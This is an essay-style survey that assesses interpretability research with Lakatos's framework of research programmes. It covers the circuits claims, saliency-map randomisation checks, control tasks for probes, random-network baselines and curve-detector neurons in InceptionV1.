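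Four cases cannot show how often a field in trouble recovers. They are famous because they ended clearly, and nobody has counted the fields that adopted good controls and faded anyway, or those that ignored their critics and turned out to be right. Knowing how each case ended also makes its decisive features much easier to pick out. In 2014 a fair-minded observer could have dismissed both approaches to the genetics of depression, since the candidate-gene studies contradicted each other and the genome-wide studies had found nothing. Similarly, LIGO's original detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 without detecting a gravitational wave.

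At that stage the geneticists' request for larger samples sounded much like the cold fusion researchers' request for better palladium. But an observer could have seen a difference at the time, because the geneticists had fixed in advance the threshold a result must pass, and their method had just worked for schizophrenia, where a larger sample had raised the number of genetic regions linked to the disorder from about twenty to more than a hundred. The cold fusion researchers could not specify which palladium would work and had no similar success to cite.

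## What interpretability researchers hold fixed and what they revise

Before anyone can apply Lakatos's test to interpretability, they have to identify its hard core and protective belt. Newton's core was in print from the start. Interpretability has nothing so definite, and the closest equivalent is a list from March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay based mainly on a network that classifies images, made three claims:

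1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each one corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, and sometimes to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. One car detector, for example, looks for wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even in networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

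Olah and colleagues modelled their list of claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues stated their claims strongly while calling them speculative. They also meant the claims as advice on how to study networks, so the list is partly what Lakatos called a positive heuristic.

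Their evidence for universality was anecdotal, and they wrote that circuits research could survive without it, although researchers might then have to concentrate on a few important networks. They implied that it could not survive losing either of the other two claims, about features and circuits. In Lakatos's terms, they put features and circuits in the hard core and universality in the protective belt. They also wrote that finding a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and then finding it in an animal's brain would be very strong evidence for universality.

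### A reconstruction in three layers

Nobody seems to have set out a hard core and protective belt for interpretability as a whole. The version below is a proposal that none of the researchers named here has endorsed.

| Layer | Claims | Usual response when a prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Trained networks contain structure that people can find and state | Keep the claim and look again |
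| Inner belt | Features are the basic units, networks represent them as directions (the linear representation hypothesis), and circuits connect them | Argue about the claim, and sometimes replace it |
| Outer belt | A particular method, such as a heat map, a probe or a sparse autoencoder, reveals the structure | Repair the method or drop it |

Suppose a probe fails to find the tense of a sentence in a network's activations. The researcher can blame the training examples or the choice of layer, both of which belong to the outer belt. She can revise the inner belt by concluding that the network represents tense, but not as a direction. Or she can conclude that this network does not represent tense. In each case, she can still believe that the network contains structure she could find.

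### How much to put in the core

That flexibility is a problem because, if the core is only the claim that there is structure to find, hardly any result counts against it. Researchers who find none can always hope for a better method, yet a single success is enough to make the claim true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite several studies as evidence that some networks have learned genuine algorithms.

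Newton's core was also hard to refute, but astronomers needed it to make their predictions. Le Verrier could not have used the planets' masses and positions to work out where to look for Neptune without the law of gravitation. Interpretability researchers do not use the claim that networks contain structure in a comparable way. When they predict that a method will find directions people can interpret, they derive the prediction from their assumptions about the method and about directions.

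Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more substantial claim, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, about how much of a network people can understand. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which matter to the computation but which no explanation could make clear to a person.

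Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true. They regard it as a precondition for the field's success and think a convincing case against even the weak form should make researchers consider working on something else. So this version of the core could in principle fail. But nobody can test it until someone defines what it means to understand "most" of a network's behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work.

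If the core is instead the claim that features are the basic units of networks, results published by 2025 already count against it. Some of them come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A small dictionary misses some features. In a larger one, a feature may split into several narrower ones, and even those turn out to be divisible. This is awkward for anyone who thinks features are to networks what cells are to organisms. A defender can reply that the fault lies with the autoencoder, which is part of the outer belt, and not with the core.

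The same result can therefore refute a programme or merely discredit a tool, depending on which claims one counts as the programme's core. Olah and colleagues placed the claims about features and circuits in the core, but researchers who have since rejected features as the basic units still regard themselves as doing interpretability. One way to account for both facts is to treat interpretability like the genetics of depression, which is one field with two rival programmes. The belief that there is structure to find defines the field, and the claims about features and circuits form the core of one programme within it. Those claims are risky enough for Lakatos's test of the programme to be informative.

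### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Most researchers who study features and circuits call their work mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four conditions its explanations must meet. An explanation must concern the network itself, not any larger software system around it. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions. It must trace the causes from input to output without gaps, and it must be falsifiable.

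Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer, which is a stricter standard of accuracy than many researchers use. An explanation can give the same outputs as the network and still be wrong about how the network reaches them, just as two pupils can get the same answer by different methods. An explanation that meets the stricter standard makes a prediction about every layer as well as the output, so critics have many more chances to find a mistake.

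The definition also excludes behaviour that nobody could explain from a single network. An assistant may behave this way when it searches the web, runs programs or works with other assistants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and suggest that a separate field may have to study whole systems.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) also defines the field by its search for causal mechanisms, and it calls the idea that features are a network's fundamental components a core working assumption, though not a universal one. It points out that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve, and sometimes for the neuron or direction that represents it. Someone who claims to have discovered a new feature may therefore mean that the network represents something unexpected, or only that they have found another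 neuron or direction that represents a known property.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the true level, and Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. Feature splitting is then less of a problem, because a coarse dictionary and a fine one can both be useful. But this pluralism also gives up much of the 2020 claim. If any useful division will do, no discovery about splitting could show that features are not the basic units. By Lakatos's standard, the change is ad hoc unless it leads to new predictions, such as which division will work best for which purpose.

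### A paradigm in crisis, or no paradigm yet

Researchers who write about the state of interpretability have tended to draw on the historian Thomas Kuhn rather than on Lakatos. Kuhn thought that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Puzzles that the paradigm cannot solve accumulate as anomalies until the science enters a crisis, and eventually a new paradigm takes over. Before a field has its first paradigm, its researchers do not agree even about what to study.

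In 2020 Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was still at that early stage. Researchers disagreed about what they were studying, how to study it and how to tell good work from bad. Some wanted benchmarks and others tests with users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standards of natural science and argued that circuits could meet them, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. Five years later, according to Williams and colleagues, people still often described the field as lacking a paradigm.

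Lee Sharkey disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of thought through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied what a neuron does by looking for the stimuli that excited it most, and interpretability researchers do the same with artificial neurons. They also switch off parts of a network, much as neuroscientists cool part of a brain to deactivate it.

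Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that networks contained any intelligible structure, so simply finding some was an achievement. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, caused a crisis for this wave. Sharkey finds that odd, because neuroscientists had been reporting similar neurons since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers then turned from single neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

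By mid-2025 he thought the second wave was in crisis too. Besides the splitting of features, he lists these anomalies:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers cannot say in general where such a feature begins and ends.
- Features lie in particular geometric arrangements that the theory does not explain.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to extend over several layers.
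- Attempts to put sparse autoencoders to practical use have had mixed results.

Sharkey calls his own account vague and subjective, and he has a stake in it, because his team is developing a possible successor called parameter decomposition. He also concedes that interpretability may well lack a paradigm if it is treated as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience. But the anomalies do not depend on his view of history, and other researchers can check them.

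Lakatos would have asked whether the move from neurons to directions predicted anything new, since he did not take a list of anomalies as proof of degeneration. He would also have asked whether parameter decomposition changes the programme's core. The method divides up a network's weights instead of its activations, and it treats mechanisms instead of features as the basic units. For researchers whose core includes the claim that features are basic, this resembles Asaph Hall's proposal to alter the law of gravity, but if their core is only that there is structure to find, it is more like adding a planet and keeping the law.

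### One programme or several

Sharkey's history concerns people who call their work mechanistic, but that label has several meanings. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four. Some people use the label only for explanations in terms of causes inside the network, while others use it for any study of a network's internals. It can also refer to the work of a particular community or to interpretability as a whole.

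Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the confusion arose when two research communities met. Researchers in language processing were publishing studies of how networks handle grammar by 2016, and they held the first workshop of their own in 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from the heat maps that then dominated research on image classifiers. This was a real change of approach in image research, but in 2021 Olah's group turned to language, where others were already pursuing similar aims with similar methods.

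The newcomers often came from outside natural language processing, drawn by concern about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many established researchers did not know the community existed. When the two groups met, the established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results. Jacob Andreas, for example, called it the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

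A programme in Lakatos's sense depends on shared claims, so a social divide does not by itself make two programmes. The two communities that study language models make fairly similar claims, and Saphra and Wiegreffe think they have too much in common to stay apart. The sharper division is between kinds of explanation. A heat map shows which parts of an input affected the output and need not assume anything about features. A probe shows what information the activations contain, while a circuit is supposed to show how the network uses it. Researchers could give up any one of these and keep the others, so interpretability looks more like several programmes with a common aim than a single one.

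The divide still matters for judging novelty, because a finding can surprise one community when another has known it for years, as happened with polysemantic neurons. Judging whether a result was expected therefore means considering what neuroscientists and earlier language researchers knew. One community may also know about pitfalls before another does. Years before sparse autoencoders became popular, language researchers had found that many probing methods, without proper controls, seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

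### A Lakatosian verdict on a neighbouring field

The nearest thing to a full Lakatosian appraisal is *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, in which Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) assess their own field, the branch of neuroscience that uses artificial neural networks to explain brains. They propose that its core is the claim that these networks are the best way to model how brains compute, represent and learn. The protective belt contains more specific hypotheses, for example that a certain type of image classifier is a good model of human vision.

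Doerig and colleagues conclude that the programme is "highly progressive" and that its failures guide further research rather than block it. Much of their evidence is a history of researchers changing their networks in response to criticism. In the early 2010s, networks that had learned to classify photographs turned out to match activity in the visual areas of primate brains. Critics objected that these networks lacked the brain's feedback connections and needed far more labelled examples than any child does. Researchers then built networks with feedback, which matched the brain's later responses better, and networks that learn without labels, which did at least as well as the old ones.

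A better fit after a repair is weak evidence by Lakatos's standard, since the researchers already knew about the mismatch. The novel predictions that Doerig and colleagues describe are stronger evidence. Several teams used a network to design images that should strongly excite particular neurons in an animal's brain, and the neurons fired more than they did for natural images. Another team derived a map of object types from a network and found that it matched how neurons in the macaque brain respond, including neurons in a region whose function nobody had been able to describe. But Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that newer networks are better at recognising objects but no better at predicting how neurons fire.

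*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, had meanwhile argued that such networks account for almost no results from psychological research. Golan, Taylor and colleagues, including Doerig, replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023) that no experiment could refute neural networks as a class, because a network can in principle imitate almost any computation. They compared neural networks to a language for stating hypotheses, each of which may be false. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann et al., 2023) added that the limitations of one year's networks often disappear in the next. For example, early image classifiers relied too much on texture, while some recent ones rely on shape much as people do.

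Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that this defence answered a claim they had never made. They agreed that one bad model does not refute all neural networks, and they expected networks to remain important in vision research. They objected that researchers avoid severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail. A network can predict brain activity for the wrong reasons, for example by responding to textures that happen to accompany the shapes the brain responds to. Only an experiment that varies shape and texture separately can show which one the network is using. According to Bowers et al., journals make matters worse by asking researchers who find a mismatch to fix the network before they can publish.

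One study reported that language models predict nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in the brain's responses to sentences. But in three of its four datasets, the explainable part was only 4 to 10 per cent of the total variation, and the models also predicted activity in areas that do not process language. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) restates the case for severe tests.

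The core that Doerig and colleagues chose is about as hard to refute as the claim that networks contain structure to find. Defenders of such a core can treat every failure as a guide to further work, so whether the programme counts as progressive depends entirely on how demanding its successful tests were. One of the critics' cases shows how a simple control can weaken an apparent confirmation. A team had reported that networks come to divide colours into categories, roughly as people do, because they learn to recognise objects. But an appendix to the team's paper reported that an untrained network also showed the effect to some degree.

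## Saliency maps and the test of randomised weights

Researchers also use untrained networks to check saliency maps, heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. In 2018, several popular methods for making these maps failed the check. People still use the maps, and researchers have since disputed the check and applied it to other methods.

### How a gradient map works

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, and the classifier returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". The simplest saliency map shows how much the score for one class would change if a given pixel became very slightly brighter. In calculus this is a derivative:

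importance of pixel *i* = ∂(score for the class) ÷ ∂(brightness of pixel *i*)

The derivatives for all the pixels form the gradient, which software displays as a map in which the largest values stand out. If a model's score were simply 3 times the first pixel plus 0.1 times the second, the derivatives would be 3 and 0.1, and the map would correctly show that the first pixel matters more. In a deep network, the derivatives differ from image to image, and they describe only how the score responds to tiny changes in the given image.

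People read much more into the maps than that. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears, and viewers conclude that the ears mattered most in how the network classified the picture as a cat.

Gradient maps often look like static, and between 2014 and 2017 researchers proposed many improvements, including these:

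- Guided backpropagation throws away negative values while it works backwards through the network, which gives much sharper pictures.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image, each with some random noise added.
- Integrated gradients fades the image in from a baseline, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the way.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late layer of the network and highlights blurry regions instead of single pixels.

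### Scrambling the network

People tended to choose among the many saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on the idea that a map of what a network has learned must change when that learning is removed.

In the first test, they took Inception v3, a standard network for classifying photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end. After each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

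In the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a properly trained network. They pointed out that if an explanation of a medical scan stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained anything about the diagnosis.

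Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one test photograph, the outline of the bird stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched those of the original map.

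Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. The two sets of images looked strikingly similar. To explain the similarity, they worked out the gradient for a very simple network that slides one small filter over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky and changes at the edge of a wing, so even a random filter produces a map with outlines.

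People recognise objects by their outlines, so a map that traces outlines looks like a sensible explanation whatever the network has learned. A sensible-looking map is therefore about as likely whether or not the method reflects how the network reached its output, so it is hardly evidence that the method does.

### Objections to the test

Some researchers thought the tests were unfair to guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so a correct map would highlight it for both the random and the trained network. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined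 the right answer. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted both objects for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. Their evidence is mostly example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test gives an excellent score to a method that outputs pure random noise, because two maps of noise do not resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be partly why they passed. In a different test, which blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the class score falls, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

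They also argued that maps should stay somewhat similar when only the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. This is a good defence for partly randomised networks, but it does not explain why the guided backpropagation maps stayed similar when all the layers were random.

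Both groups of critics accept that a map should depend on the network it explains. Their results mean that failing the randomised-weights test may be due to the choice of task, and that passing it is not evidence of quality.

### What the importance values cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides credit among features by a rule from game theory, attracted users partly because they satisfy tidy mathematical conditions such as completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the importance values to add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score on a baseline. Linearity requires that if a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's importance depends only on its own contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method satisfying both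 conditions can reliably answer the questions people usually use it to answer.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income alone, and an applicant scores 0.7 where the baseline scores 0.2. Completeness then requires the importance of income to be 0.5, the difference between the two scores. The model's score might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at a lower income and be falling at the applicant's. A pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second, but the importance of income is 0.5 in both.

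Neural networks are flexible enough to take either shape, and the proof extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses the importance values to decide between two ways the model might behave near an input. In the worst case, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how the methods perform in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. However, the image experiments tested the methods on single pixels, while people who look at a heat map are usually interested in whole regions.

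The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, by the definition of a derivative. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a classifier's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the classifier's output cannot change too abruptly.

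### Whether the maps help people

A map could be mathematically imperfect and still teach people something about a classifier, but an early experiment was discouraging. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a 2017 paper on a rival method, 50 people looked at two kinds of saliency map and rated how much a network relied on a photograph and how much on its caption. The two kinds of map never both conveyed correctly which mattered more. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps improved people's predictions of a classifier's answers, but only to 60.7 per cent correct. On images the classifier got wrong, people predicted its answer correctly less than half the time.

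The largest of these studies is by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants. They first saw images together with a classifier's answers, and most of them also saw saliency maps. They then had to predict its answers to new images without any maps. The study used three tasks, and these are the results from the last of three rounds:

| Task | Correct without maps | Correct with Grad-CAM | Correct with SmoothGrad |
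|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, where the classifier relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two kinds of leaf that are hard for non-experts to tell apart | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, no method improved predictions in the third task. The study also had a good control, in which some participants saw maps computed from the image alone, without the classifier. In the husky task, these participants did no better than people who saw no maps, so the benefit of the other maps in that task came from information about the classifier.

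Saliency maps are most useful when a classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture, such as the snow instead of the animal, because they can reveal which part it is using. They are less useful for other kinds of mistakes.

### Whether the improvements predicted anything

Most of the improved methods repaired a defect that was already visible. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were meant to produce clearer pictures, which is not a prediction about networks. The values from integrated gradients are guaranteed to add up correctly, but the guarantee follows from algebra, so no experiment could have contradicted it. Users did draw a risky conclusion from such values, that changing a feature with zero importance would have no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this does not hold in general.

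All the methods imply that hiding the highlighted pixels should lower the class score, and some do well on this test. But Colin and colleagues found that success on such tests did not predict which maps would help people. The improvement in the husky task is the strongest confirmed prediction, and it came years after the methods appeared, from researchers evaluating them.

Leavitt and Morcos saw the lack of predictions as a general weakness of interpretability. In a "post-mortem" on saliency, they blamed reliance on intuition and called for hypotheses that could turn out false. They illustrated this by refining a claim about neurons. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but finding them proves little. A better hypothesis is that switching them off lowers the network's accuracy.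 An even better one is that switching off neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. A rival hypothesis is that switching off a direction spread across many neurons does more damage.

Their motto came from Popper, but the last step, with its rival hypothesis and specific prediction, is close to what Lakatos wanted. They also noticed that some critics of saliency methods had designed better ones, and that other researchers then found serious limitations in those. They took this as evidence that repeated testing is valuable. Lakatos would have added that each new method should predict something its predecessor did not, and few of the new methods did.

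Both the methods and the test are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test to networks that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, whose saliency maps changed substantially when its weights were scrambled. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces new saliency methods. By two of three measures, one of them produced nearly the same map after scrambling, which in 2018 would have counted as grounds for rejecting the method. The paper cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool".

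### Control tasks for probes

Language researchers faced a similar problem with probes. If a probe can read the part of speech of each word from a network's activations, the network may have learned grammar, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) distinguished the two by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be number 17 and "ran" always number 4. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its number. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

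They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good without the control, which shows that the second could have memorised almost anything. The control also affected comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

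A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word representations, almost as accurate as on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang took the second layer's much higher selectivity as a sign that it had learned something about parts of speech, though accuracy alone suggested it had learned almost nothing.

Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task is unlike natural language and that a simple look-up table would solve it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights instead of a trained one, so the selectivity score depends on the network as well as the probe.

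The general idea has lasted anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents control tasks as standard method. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a test, adds a second control, the best classifier that someone could build from surface differences between the texts. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) warns that some controls come out at exactly 50 per cent by construction, so beating them proves nothing.

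### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without the stricter threshold that geneticists use when they run many tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for a similar effect in a neural network. They took BERT, a widely used language model, replaced all its weights with random numbers and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. They also collected comparable reports on other methods, including sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers.

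Their remedy is a hypothesis test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on a number of randomised copies, and then calculate a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 randomised copies of the network, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. To pass at that level, the trained network had to do better than every copy.

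For film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against guessing. The third experiment tested whether a small language model represents where places are. Its baseline kept the model's input word vectors and scrambled the layers above them. The word vectors alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, and the trained model's last layers beat the scrambled ones by about 25. These figures come from different layers, so they give only a rough idea of how much the effect shrinks when the baseline is the scrambled model instead of guessing.

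BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the film-review result. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a modest but real advantage can easily fail a test that requires beating all 20.

### Where the comparison with the prism fails

Comparing scrambled weights to Robert Wood's missing prism works fairly well for guided backpropagation, but it can mislead for probes. With the prism gone, nothing could spread the beam into a spectrum, so the bright points had to come from the observer.

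A random network, by contrast, still receives the film review and passes on a jumbled version of it. Even in a fully randomised BERT, each word has its own fixed list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a sentence gives a rough record of which words it contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. So the network does contain the information the probe finds, but it would be a mistake to credit the network's training with it. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about the handwritten digits.

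A positive result on a random network is therefore evidence against the claim that training produced the structure, but not against the claim that the activations contain it. Neither a positive nor a negative result shows whether the network uses the information.

Some researchers now choose their controls with this in mind. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics and notes that random networks also compute many smooth functions of space and time. It therefore requires each trained network to outperform untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) repeats its main analysis with randomly chosen directions.

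### Langmuir's symptoms and the five questions

Guided backpropagation fits Langmuir's first symptom, since its maps stayed much the same no matter how much of the network's learning was erased. The maps' fine detail is a mild case of the third, because it suggests a precision that few people had checked. The other symptoms are mostly absent. The maps are vivid rather than barely detectable. Their defenders answered criticism with experiments, and support has not dwindled to nothing.

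The researchers involved did not judge saliency by Lakatos's criterion, so these answers to the five questions are an interpretation of their results.

1. *What did researchers predict, and when?* The inventors of the maps predicted little about networks. The first prediction that could clearly fail was that a map should change with the weights, and it came from people testing the methods.
2. *Did others expect otherwise?* The failures surprised Adebayo and colleagues, though theoretical work from the same year had suggested that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. That plain gradients would pass was nearly certain, since they are computed from the weights, so their success is weak evidence.
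3. *What did they find?* Some methods depended on the trained weights and others hardly did, at least on ordinary images. The maps that passed helped people with some tasks and not with others.
4. *What did they then change?* They changed the methods, the scoring and the test images, all of which belong to the outer belt.
5. *Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it?* For the maps, very little beyond their use in spotting a classifier's reliance on the background. As a series of theories about why networks decide as they do, they look degenerating. The control has a better record, because researchers who applied it to probes found that many apparent discoveries shrank or disappeared, while some survived.

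## Single neurons in an image classifier, from the 2020 claims to the 2026 re-reading

Saliency maps are meant to explain one answer at a time. In 2020 a group at OpenAI took on a more ambitious project, which aimed to work out what the individual neurons in a trained network do. They chose InceptionV1, a 2014 network from Google that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The resulting series of articles, called the Circuits thread, began with three claims by Olah and colleagues about features, circuits and universality.

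### Evidence for curve detectors

The thread's most thorough case is a family of ten neurons in an early layer, 3b. *Curve Detectors* (2020) claims that these neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that merely accompanies curves, that the curve's size, colour and texture matter little, that the neurons have no other significant function, and that together they cover every orientation.

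The researchers began with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it excites the chosen neuron as strongly as possible. They got curves every time, even when they rewarded the program for varied images. These images show only what excites a neuron most, so the researchers also tested one of the ten, neuron 3b:379, on ordinary photographs. It fired in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The strongest responses were to curves, but the neuron also fired for many images in which he had seen none. When the team weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

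To explain the rest, they traced which units in the previous layer had made the neuron fire, and often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. They suggested that in these cases the neuron was better at detecting curves than a person. Blondlot's supporters also blamed other people's eyesight, so this would be a poor defence on its own, but the team also ran a test that did not depend on anyone's eyes, using curves drawn by computer. The best of these pushed the neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average. The response faded as they rotated the curve away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Sharp angles excited the neuron less than arcs, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. So the effect varies with its supposed cause, unlike the effects on Langmuir's list. One weakness is that barely visible changes to the drawings could shift the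 response by several standard deviations.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, and rebuilt the procedure as an artificial network that people can follow.

The fourth claim is the weakest. A plot of the ten neurons' responses has two large gaps and some smaller ones, at orientations where no neuron responds well to curves. Another group of neurons, which detect double curves, partly explains the gaps. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers found more curve detectors that filled in gaps. If they are right, the complete family includes directions spread over several neurons, which matters for the argument that began in 2026.

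### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse

Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, so curve detectors in a network could not be a new fact about vision. A stranger family of neurons, described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), offered a better chance of discovering one. These neurons respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Cameras often produce this pattern at the edge of an object by blurring the background, so detecting it would help a network find outlines. The paper examines the neurons much as earlier work had examined the curve detectors, using optimised images, photographs and computer-drawn patterns, and it finds similar neurons in other image classifiers.

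The prediction appeared in tentative form in March 2020, when Olah and colleagues mentioned that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a feature that researchers might find in artificial networks before anyone found it in an animal. They did not name a species or brain region, or estimate how many such cells there should be.

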